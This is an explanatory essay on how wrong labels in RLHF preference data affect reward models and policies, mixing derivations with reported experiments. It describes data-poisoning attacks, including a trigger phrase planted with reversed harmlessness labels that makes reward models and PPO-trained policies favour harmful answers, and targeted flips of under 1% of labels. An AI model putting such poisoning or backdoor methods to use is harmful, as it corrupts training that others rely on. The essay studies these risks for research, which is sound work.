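# Poisoned preference data in reward models, and what it shows about mistaken moral feedback

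## How human comparisons train a model, and how they can be wrong

Language models learn part of their behaviour from human comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks one as better, and training then pushes the model toward the kind of response that wins. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first tried it on control problems and later on summarising text. OpenAI then used it to make GPT-3 follow written instructions, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, and the method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

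Some of the judgments are moral, such as whether a response was cruel or helped someone do harm. Raters sometimes get these wrong, and a model trained on their judgments might copy the mistakes or learn to judge correctly despite them. The closest thing to a measured answer comes from experiments on corrupted preference data, in which researchers reverse or alter a known share of the judgments, train on the result and record what changes. In a smaller body of work, researchers measure the biases already present in unaltered data.

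RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two others, one that trains the model to imitate good example answers and a newer one that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics and code. No program can check whether a reply was fair or kind, so training on such matters still relies heavily on comparisons. The rater is now often another language model. Lambert estimates that one comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model.

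### One comparison, from rater to policy

Suppose a user writes that his brother lent him money and has clearly forgotten, and asks whether he has to bring it up. Response A advises telling the brother, and Response B advises keeping quiet because the brother can afford the loss. A rater marks A as better. The prompt, the two responses, and the mark together form a preference comparison, and the mark is its label.

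A label records only that a rater preferred answer A to answer B. Both answers may be poor, and the label usually doesn't show how strong the preference was. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters express how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

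Nobody can label every response a model will ever produce, so developers train a second model to predict the labels. This is the reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and labels is an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

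Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability that A wins depends only on the difference in scores. Equal scores give A an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Some disagreement is therefore expected even if the scores are exactly right. When A leads by 2, about 12 raters in 100 will mark B.

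Training adjusts the scores until the observed labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols $y_w$ and $y_l$ stand for the labelled winner and loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. The reward margin is the score of the response that should win minus the score of the one that should lose. If a reward model already scores response A above response B by 2, a label favouring A gives a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the scores. A label favouring B gives a loss of 2.13 and pushes on the score difference about seven times as strongly. The loss is the same whether that surprising label is mistaken or correct, so the model recovers from a mistake only if other comparisons move the scores back.

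The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the rater preferred. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on uncorrupted judgments of harmlessness and got 73%, which they call very strong for such a difficult task. The held-out labels come from the same pool of raters as the training labels, so the figure measures agreement with those raters. If the raters all shared a mistake, a reward model that learned it would score higher on this test than one that didn't.

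The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that people will actually talk to. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its standard objective as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this step. KL divergence measures the drift. It is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference model. If the two models are identical, it is zero. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward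 model is accurate only on responses like the ones it learned from, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

They also give the exact solution, and it is useful for thinking about errors:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because the score sits in an exponent, a modest error in it can cause a large change in behaviour. If mistaken labels raise B's score by 1 relative to A's, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ideal policy's odds of producing B rather than A are about seven times what they should be. The formula also includes the reference model's probability for each response, so a response that model would almost never produce stays rare unless its score is extremely high. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, so the formula gives only the direction and rough size of the effect.

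Three procedures recur in the experiments. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and small updates make the higher-scoring ones more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and uses $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. Best-of-N draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy.

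Under PPO, a wrong label must first distort the reward model, and the distortion matters only if the policy writes responses that benefit from it. Under DPO, the label affects the policy directly. DPO also gives a comparison more weight the more strongly the policy disagrees with its label, so a reversed label on an easy case changes the policy more than one on a close case, much as it would in a reward model.

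### The two datasets most studies use

Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") mostly from US crowdworkers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance platform Upwork. The workers chatted with a model and saw two candidate responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response, so training a harmless model requires treating the chosen response as the worse one. The paper lists about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

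Bai and colleagues let workers decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful, and hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light checking. But roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. Poisoning experiments often corrupt a share of labels no larger than that. One worker with a firm but mistaken view could in principle supply as many wrong labels, at least on subjects where the view made a difference. Rando and Tramèr add that the same worker wrote the prompt and judged the responses, so nobody else looked at either.

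The ratings in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) come from OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than from people. Cui and colleagues gathered about 64,000 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Most training methods need winners and losers rather than scores. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which uses both datasets, turns the scores into pairs in a common way, with the highest-scoring answer overall as the winner and a random pick from the other three as the loser. Cui and colleagues did not set out to include conversations about safety, so the dataset is much less useful for studying cruelty or harm than for studying what happens to honesty when feedback goes wrong.

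As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and data from AI raters as the reverse, with more consistent labels whose errors lean the same way. If that is right, experiments that corrupt HH-RLHF, which has human labels, and UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, start with different kinds of error, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both. Human data is low-bias only in comparison with AI data, however, and Lambert lists several biases in it.

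Both sets are old by the field's standards, but outside researchers work with the data they can get. Companies treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

### How much raters already disagree

The preference labels that experimenters start with always contain errors. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected error rates from earlier work and put them at roughly 20 to 40%. Only one entry in their table is for people, crowdworkers who got 19 to 37% of preferences wrong on a set of question-answering prompts. The other entries are for AI judges, with error rates from 15 to about 41%, and for reward models, with rates from 21 to 37%.

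Anthropic's researchers checked the HH-RLHF data directly by labelling about 320 comparisons themselves. They agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of them, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect that the sample was harder than the dataset as a whole. They also report that their largest reward model, which was trained on the crowdworkers' comparisons, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which is weak evidence that a model can judge better than the people it learned from.

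For UltraFeedback, three students compared 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from the dataset itself. GPT-4 matched an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students matched one another between 55 and 58% of the time. These figures are close to the 63% but not directly comparable with it, because Cui and colleagues allowed ties, which puts chance agreement at 33%. GPT-4 matched the majority vote of the three students more often, at 68.6%.

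The 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers in HH-RLHF is compatible with several different error rates, so it can't by itself establish how often either group was wrong. Suppose two raters each pick the better response three times in four, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. Agreement would also be 63% if the researchers were always right and the crowdworkers erred on 37% of the pairs. The same figure could also arise if many of the pairs had no better response at all.

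### Four kinds of wrong label

The corruption rate is the share of comparisons whose label is wrong by a study's own standard. On its own, it predicts little, because wrong labels differ in how they relate to one another and to the judged content.

The simplest errors are random flips, in which a label is reversed by chance, regardless of the comparison. For example, a rater who thinks the brother should hear about the loan clicks on B by mistake at the end of a long shift. Gao and colleagues simulate this by giving every label the same fixed probability of being reversed.

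Other flips are few and deliberate. Someone who wants the model to excuse debtors, for example, would reverse only the labels that most affect how it scores such excuses. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can reverse only a limited number of labels and wants to promote or demote a particular outcome. In the most extreme case, reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to achieve the attacker's goal. People who make honest mistakes don't pick out the labels with the most effect, so these results are best read as a worst case.

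Patterned corruption consists of wrong labels that share a feature the model can learn. For example, a rater might mark the dishonest advice as better whenever the debt is to a relative, but judge everything else soundly. The feature can be a topic, as here, or a fixed phrase in the prompt, called a trigger. Rando and Tramèr used a trigger, making the labels wrong where the phrase appeared and leaving the others unchanged. The overall corruption rate can be very misleading for errors of this kind. If 500 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons concern debts to relatives, and all 500 are labeled wrongly, the overall rate is 0.5%. But the *local* corruption rate, the rate within that kind of prompt, is 100%, so the reward model has no sound example of that kind to learn from.

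Rater bias is a tendency among sincere raters to favor some feature other than the quality they were asked to judge. It can occur without malice or unusual beliefs, as when raters asked which advice is more honest choose the advice that will make the user feel better. Lambert lists several such features, including length, formatting, the way a response opens, and sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's false or unsound beliefs. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred responses with links that led nowhere, which are about the easiest falsehood to catch. Researchers set the rate of flips themselves, but to measure the rate of bias, someone has to judge the same responses again by a better method.

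Real data surely contains a mixture of these kinds of error, and they are not always easy to tell apart. A rater who sincerely believes that a forgotten debt no longer has to be repaid would leave labels that look like patterned corruption. It is a separate question whether the two are similar enough for results about corrupted labels to apply to sincere mistakes.

### Wrong by whose standard

In each of these experiments, "wrong" means wrong by a standard the experimenters chose, and the standards differ. Gao and colleagues trained a large reward model on each dataset's human comparisons, treated it as the gold standard, and counted any label that disagreed with it as wrong. Their standard was therefore itself learned from raters' preferences. Rando and Tramèr treated the original HH-RLHF labels as correct and their own reversals as incorrect, although researchers and crowdworkers had disagreed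 on more than a third of the sampled labels. Fu and colleagues corrupted UltraFeedback by marking as the winner the response that was worse on one chosen quality, such as honesty, though it might still have been the better response overall. Wu and colleagues argue that preferences have no gold standard, so even a careful human check cannot reliably distinguish a planted label from an unusual opinion.

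A paper that reports 10% corruption has usually corrupted 10% of a dataset that already contained an unknown share of wrong labels, and the two rates do not simply add up. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, reversing a random tenth of all the labels would spoil some good ones and correct some bad ones, raising the error rate from 25% to 30%. Existing errors also limit what the experiments can show about morality, because the experiments measure how far a model moves from a reference set of judgments. If the reference judgments about the brother's loan were mistaken, a model that moved away from them would count as damaged even though it might have improved.

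Researchers and commentators interpret the results in three ways. Some think mistaken labels mostly cancel out, because the errors go in different directions and the correct majority determines the scores. Others think a few errors can corrupt a model if they are consistent, because a model learns a rule from consistent examples whether or not the rule is good. A third group thinks deliberate errors and accidental clicks both matter less than ordinary rater bias, which affects the whole dataset and which adding similar raters would only reinforce.

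## The view that mistaken labels average out

Raters misread responses, lose concentration and click the wrong button. If these mistakes are unrelated to the responses' content, they favour no particular kind of answer, and correct labels on similar comparisons should outnumber them. On this view, mistaken feedback makes a model less confident rather than wrong, and collecting more feedback makes up for it.

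Preference datasets often hold only one label per pair, so the labels that outweigh a mistaken one have to come from other pairs. If a rater misclicks on the question about the brother's loan, no second rater corrects that label, but the dataset may hold several hundred other comparisons between an honest answer and a convenient one. A reward model that has learned to treat these comparisons as alike will still give the honest advice about the loan the higher score.

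### What random flips do to the scores

Raters who made no slips might prefer the honest answer in 80 of 100 comparisons of this kind. If each label then has a 30% chance of being reversed, on average 56 of the 80 labels for the honest answer stay the same, and 6 of the 20 labels against it become labels for it. The honest answer then wins by 62 to 38 instead of 80 to 20.

More generally, let $p$ be the true probability that raters prefer the better response, and let random flips reverse a share $e$ of the labels. The labels will then show a preference of

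$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

So random flips multiply the better response's lead over an even split by $1-2e$. The lead shrinks as $e$ grows, but it doesn't change sign until $e$ passes one half. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the same rule holds for DPO, where a policy that fits the flipped comparisons perfectly ends up with $p'$ instead of $p$.

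A reward model that fits the labels perfectly sets the margin between two responses to the log-odds of the observed preference, $\ln\big(p'/(1-p')\big)$. For a true preference of 80%, the numbers are:

| Labels flipped | Observed preference | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The margin halves at a flip rate of about 22%. Clear preferences lose a larger share of their margin than close ones. A 99% preference loses half its margin at about 8% flips, while a nearly even preference doesn't lose half until almost 25%. With 10% of labels flipped, no response can appear to win more than 90% of the time, so no margin can exceed 2.20. A reply that almost everyone finds monstrous therefore scores closer to one that is only slightly worse than the alternative.

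How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, which random flips don't change in this calculation. In PPO and DPO, margin size also matters, but the ideal policy depends on the score divided by $\beta$, so halving every margin has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The policy stays closer to the reference model but still moves in the right direction.

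Researchers interpret this result in opposite ways. Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO does not tolerate noise, since the learned probabilities drift further from the true ones as more labels are flipped. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead takes the order of the responses as the goal. It gives a bound for reward models in general, on which a model that agrees closely with noisy annotations will, with high probability, also rank responses much as the true reward would. This is some reassurance for anyone who mainly wants a model to identify which of two actions is worse, but less so if the model also has to estimate how much worse.

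### The price in data

The calculation above assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a smaller lead is harder to tell from chance, and the number of comparisons needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of the lead. When the preference is nearly even, detecting it with 10% of labels flipped takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons as with clean labels. It takes about 6 times as many at 30%, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%.

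Mistaken labels are least likely to average out in small groups of comparisons. Suppose a dataset contains ten comparisons on a rare moral question, with a true preference of 80% for the better answer. With no flips, the chance that most labels favour the worse answer is less than 1%. With 30% of labels flipped, that chance rises to about 13%, with another 18% chance of a tie. With a hundred comparisons and the same flip rate, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about half a percent.

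Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show the same gap between theory and practice in a simplified model. They treat the score as a weighted sum of a response's features, so what the model values corresponds to the direction of the weights. If flips are independent of the features and the features are spread symmetrically, then with unlimited data the flips shrink the learned weights without changing their direction. In their simulations, which used limited data, random flips at rates of 10 to 40% did change the direction. The average error in direction was 0.15 with corrected labels and 0.38 with flipped ones.

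More data seems to help in practice, though slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained much smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, the labels always followed the large model's scores. In another, the researchers drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels did not match those scores. They then used the small models to pick responses by best-of-N and had the large model judge the picks.

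The best gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, whether or not the labels were noisy. The fit was somewhat looser with noisy labels, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that the noise needs more comparisons to average out. This is good evidence that further labels can be worth having even when a third of the labels are wrong. However, if the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%, so each additional label adds little.

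### Policies trained on flipped labels

In an early systematic test, Gao and colleagues trained T5 language models with 770 million parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding a helpful dialogue. They sampled pairs of responses from the starting model, labelled them with their gold reward model, and corrupted the labels at rates from 5 to 50%. After DPO training, they used the gold model to measure how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the starting model.

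Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This is roughly what one would expect if each wrong label also makes the remaining ones less informative. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat its starting point more than half the time. At 50%, it did slightly worse than its starting point. The formula doesn't predict this, since a policy with no margins to learn from should stay where it was, but training on pure noise evidently still changes the policy.

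Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise. In the first, they flipped labels at random. In the second, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model after dividing all score differences by a constant, which makes mistakes common on close pairs and rare on clear ones. In the third, they added random error to each response's score before comparing, to imitate an imperfect reward model. At the same overall noise rate, the three did about equal harm. Because the gold model both supplied the correct labels and judged the results, the labels, unlike human data, contained no errors beyond those the researchers added.

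Later experiments with DPO used larger models and found a similar slope. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, flipped labels in HH-RLHF and measured the trained model's pairwise accuracy. Luo and colleagues flipped labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and compared each policy with one trained on the unflipped labels. Liang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models on several datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge.

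| Experiment | Measure (%) | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Xie and colleagues: Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | Pairwise accuracy | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Luo and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | Wins against policy trained on unflipped labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Liang and colleagues: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Wins against an older OpenAI model | 90.6 | – | 86.2 | – | 82.7 |
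| Liang and colleagues: Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | Wins against the summaries raters preferred | 56.8 | – | 42.4 | – | 35.2 |

The Mistral row, which looks the most reassuring, is probably the easiest test. The opponent was a weak model by then, and a decent starting model may beat it most of the time without any preference training. On summaries, Llama-2 lost more than 20 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarising is more sensitive to noise because it is more objective than open-ended dialogue. As the averaging view predicts, no result in the table reaches the point where the wrong labels win, but flipping a fifth of the labels clearly hurts performance.

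The number of passes over the data also matters. A model can only average over similar comparisons if it learns what they have in common, and a model trained repeatedly on the same wrong label may memorise it instead. On the Reddit summaries, Liang and colleagues found that a second pass over unflipped labels raised Llama-2's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of labels flipped, win rates fell between the first pass and the third, from 42.4% to 39.2% for Llama-2 and from 56.8% to 48.6% for Mistral.

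### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Those experiments measured policies, whereas Wenbin Wu (2026) examined the reward model itself in *Aligning to Illusions*. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), for one pass on all 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, with 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels flipped at random.

Pairwise accuracy fell only slightly at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, and it reached chance only at 50%. The average reward margin fell much faster. Wu estimates from a fitted curve that the margin halves with 16.3% of labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

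The derivation predicts this difference, because random flips shrink the margins without changing the order of the scores, and so without changing the accuracy. Wu presents the difference as a warning that accuracy hides the damage, and it does hide some. The smaller model's errors also fit the averaging view, because the model became unsure rather than confidently mistaken. As flips increased, the share of test pairs that it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, while the share that it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not rise.

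The two halving points fall on either side of the 22% derived for an 80% preference. DeBERTa's 16.3% corresponds to a preference of about 94% under the formula, which is surely more agreement than HH-RLHF raters would show on a typical pair. But the clearest pairs contribute most to an average margin, and their margins halve first, so the 16.3% isn't very surprising.

Gemma's 32.6% is harder to explain, because under the derivation every margin should have at least halved by the time 25% of labels are flipped. Wu tested no rate between 30 and 50%, so the exact figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve. One pass of training may also have left Gemma's margins smaller than the clean labels justified, so flips had less to remove. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise. That may be right, but the two models also differ in architecture and training settings, and two models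 are too few to show a trend.

The accuracy figures understate how much individual rankings changed. With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unflipped labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, as judged by the raters' labels. Most of these were presumably close pairs, and two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starts would also disagree on some of them.

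Wu then tested whether the weaker scores led to worse choices. A separate language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from samples of up to 64, and a reward model trained on unflipped labels scored the selections. The clean model's selections scored 0.335 points higher than a random response. This improvement shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption the reward model chose no better than chance, although its own scores for its selections kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

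The rising scores carry little information, because the highest of 64 numbers will on average be higher than the highest of 8, even if the numbers come from dice rolls. Under best-of-N, the top score will therefore rise with N for any reward model, good or useless. This is a good reason not to judge a reward model by its own scores, but it doesn't suggest that random flips do special harm. When half the labels are wrong at random, they contain no information, so a model trained on them should fail.

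### Close pairs and clear pairs

The same paper contains a more serious problem for the averaging view. Wu again flipped 30% of the labels, but chose them by margin instead of at random. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as the 44% when half of all labels were flipped at random. Flipping the pairs with the *largest* margins left most of the signal intact, and DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently.

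If this is right, it matters for moral feedback, because people are most likely to make mistakes on close cases. Many raters might misjudge whether a blunt answer to a grieving user was kind, even though few would misjudge one that mocked the user.

This result is odd because a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger loss and a larger update to the model, so one would expect errors on clear pairs to do more harm. Luo and colleagues argue that, in their simplified model, clear pairs determine the direction of what the model values and close pairs determine only its scale. In their simulations, flipping 5 to 10% of labels, all on clear pairs, roughly doubled the error in direction, from 0.078 to 0.150. Wu doesn't explain how the margins used to sort the pairs were measured, which makes the disagreement hard to resolve. The finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

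It also seems to conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose second and third kinds of noise fell mostly on close pairs and did no more harm than random flips. But the two experiments corrupted close pairs differently. In Gao's noise, the chance of a wrong label approaches one half as a pair gets closer and never exceeds it, so the labels on the closest pairs are nearly random. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which consistently trained the model toward the wrong preference.

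Random flips also made the reward models rely more on length, which the derivation does not account for. In the DeBERTa results, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at 10% flips and 0.29 at 30%. At 50%, the model had learned nothing from its raters but still tended to rank longer responses higher. The correlation fell back to 0.15 as the scores bunched together, but the rank correlation, which depends only on their order, reached 0.39.

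In theory, random flips weaken every pattern in the data by the same factor, including any preference for length. The preference for length probably held up better than the others because length is easy to learn. By the rough calculation above, flipping 30% of the labels is like throwing away five-sixths of the data, and what remains may be enough to learn that longer answers tend to win but not enough to learn what makes an answer considerate. At 50%, the labels no longer contain any information about length, so the ordering must come from the model and its training. In either case, random errors can leave a model with a systematic bias. This is probably more awkward for defenders of the averaging view than the result on close pairs, because here the flips really were random.

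### What "scattered" has to mean

Defenders can reply that no group of sincere raters makes mistakes that resemble Wu's targeted flips. Someone who can't tell which of two answers is kinder will guess, and guesses are right about half the time. Different people also make different mistakes, so one rater's preference for apologies offsets another's impatience with them. Averaging removes scattered mistakes like these. Defenders can add that more data would fix the problem with length, because the model could then learn the subtler lessons that the noise had obscured.

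This reply is reasonable, and probably correct for misclicks and fatigue. But it assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong within every kind of comparison the model can recognise. Where most of the labels are wrong, the worse answer will get the higher score, even if the corruption rate across the whole dataset is low.

Uneven error rates distort what the model learns even when they are all below one half. Suppose raters wrongly reverse 5% of the labels on debts to strangers and 40% of those on debts to relatives, and that the true preference for honesty is 80% in both cases. The margin in favour of honesty is then 1.21 for strangers and 0.24 for relatives. The model still prefers honesty in both cases, but its preference is about a fifth as strong for relatives, where a slightly more charming dishonest answer could outscore an honest one.

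The reply also depends on slips being unrelated to features of the responses, such as length or warmth. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead models the chance of a flip as depending on such features, but its experiments use simulated flips, so they can't establish how real raters err. Luo and colleagues show that flips tied to a feature can change the direction of what a model learns even when they affect only a minority of labels. In their simulations, the average error in direction was 0.59 with such flips and 0.38 with random ones, though the two sets of simulated data also differed in other ways.

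Finally, the raters have to be numerous and different enough for their mistakes to cancel. When about 20 people supply most of a dataset, as they did for HH-RLHF, one person's habit can appear in thousands of labels. And averaging can at best recover what most raters would say when they are paying attention. If 60% of the labels on some question are wrong because most raters share a mistake, the formula turns a true preference of 80% for the better answer into an observed preference of 44%. Collecting more labels from the same people would then only make the model more likely to score the wrong answer higher.

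## The view that a few consistent errors are enough

Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons concern debts to relatives, and raters labelled 600 of them wrongly because they think family members shouldn't expect repayment. Only 0.6% of all the labels are wrong, but 60% of the labels about debts to relatives are. Researchers who worry about consistent errors expect a model to learn the mistaken rule for relatives, and expect the other 99,000 comparisons to do little to prevent it.

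### How a model learns an exception

Whether the other comparisons help depends on whether the reward model can distinguish debts to relatives from other subjects. For simplicity, suppose that every comparison sets an honest answer against a dishonest one, and that raters pick the dishonest answer a quarter of the time on all other subjects. A model that can't distinguish debts to relatives has to reward honesty equally on every subject. With 25,350 wrong labels in 100,000, its margin in favour of honesty is 1.08. The margin would have been 1.10 without the mistake about relatives, so the mistake does almost no damage.

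A model that can detect the subject fits the labels better by treating it separately. It sets the margin at 1.10 for everything else and at $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$ for relatives, where the dishonest answer gets the higher score. This lowers the average loss on those 1,000 comparisons from 0.94 to 0.67. The loss over the whole dataset falls by only about half a percent, so the model will probably learn the exception only if the subject is easy to detect. It usually should be for a language model, because pretraining includes a lot of text about families and money.

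Work on image classifiers had already shown the same effect. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits. When they scattered the changes at random, the trained network still classified almost every test image correctly. When they changed all the labels within groups of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%. They found that a network's answer tends to match the most common label among the training images most similar to the test image, so clustered errors change its answers while scattered ones rarely do. Their example of a clustered error is an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that label noise tied to an input's features can significantly lower a small network's accuracy even when only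 10 or 20% of labels are wrong.

In Drory's experiment, however, making 20% of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by 20 points, so the network's error rate roughly matched that of its labels. Clustering stops errors from being corrected, but it doesn't by itself make a few errors spread. The claim that a *few* errors are enough therefore has a weaker version, in which a model copies the mistake within the subject where it occurs, and a stronger version, in which the mistake also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. The weaker version is almost a matter of arithmetic, but the stronger one needs evidence from preference data.

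### What 212 reversed labels did to a reward model

Most later work refers to an experiment by Rando and Tramèr. They took the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, added a fixed phrase to the end of some prompts, and reversed the labels on those prompts so that the more harmful response was marked as preferred. The phrase appeared nowhere else, so every prompt containing it had a reversed label, however few such prompts there were. They then tested reward models on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once as written and once with the phrase added to every prompt. The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in percent, for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

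| Labels reversed | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with phrase | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The 0.5% row corresponds to 212 comparisons, which were enough to make the smaller model score the more harmful response higher in most test pairs that contained the phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not drop.

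The lowest figures are worse than they look, because even the uncorrupted 7B model agreed with the raters on only 73.3% of pairs. A model that reversed every one of its rankings would therefore score 26.7%, not 0%. With 5% of labels reversed, the score had almost fallen to that level. Further corruption probably had so little effect because hardly any rankings remained to reverse. The first 212 reversed labels took the score about two-thirds of the way from 73.3% to 26.7%.

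Random label flips had left Wu's smaller reward model with low confidence in its rankings, but Rando and Tramèr's models became confidently wrong. As the number of reversed labels grew, the pairs a model had scored furthest apart without the trigger phrase became the ones whose order it reversed by the widest margins when the phrase was added.

The error also spread beyond the topic of the corrupted examples. In one version of the experiment, Rando and Tramèr reversed labels only on prompts about murder, then tested the model on prompts about many kinds of harm. At a corruption rate of 0.5%, accuracy fell only to 54.4%, a smaller drop than when prompts of all kinds were corrupted. But it fell to 36.3% at 1% and 30.2% at 3%. The model had apparently learned that the phrase reverses the usual ranking in general, not just for murder. This is evidence for the stronger claim, but the phrase carried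 the error from one topic to the next, and a rater's honest mistake about murder would come with no such phrase.

### Why the policy took more to change

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies with PPO against the corrupted 7B reward models. They sampled answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the phrase, and scored them with an uncorrupted reward model. At corruption rates up to 4%, the phrase made no clear difference to how harmful the answers were. With the phrase, the policies began to give harmful answers at 5%, and the effect was stronger at 10%. The 7B and 13B policies changed at about the same corruption rate, and both still answered ordinary prompts as harmlessly as before.

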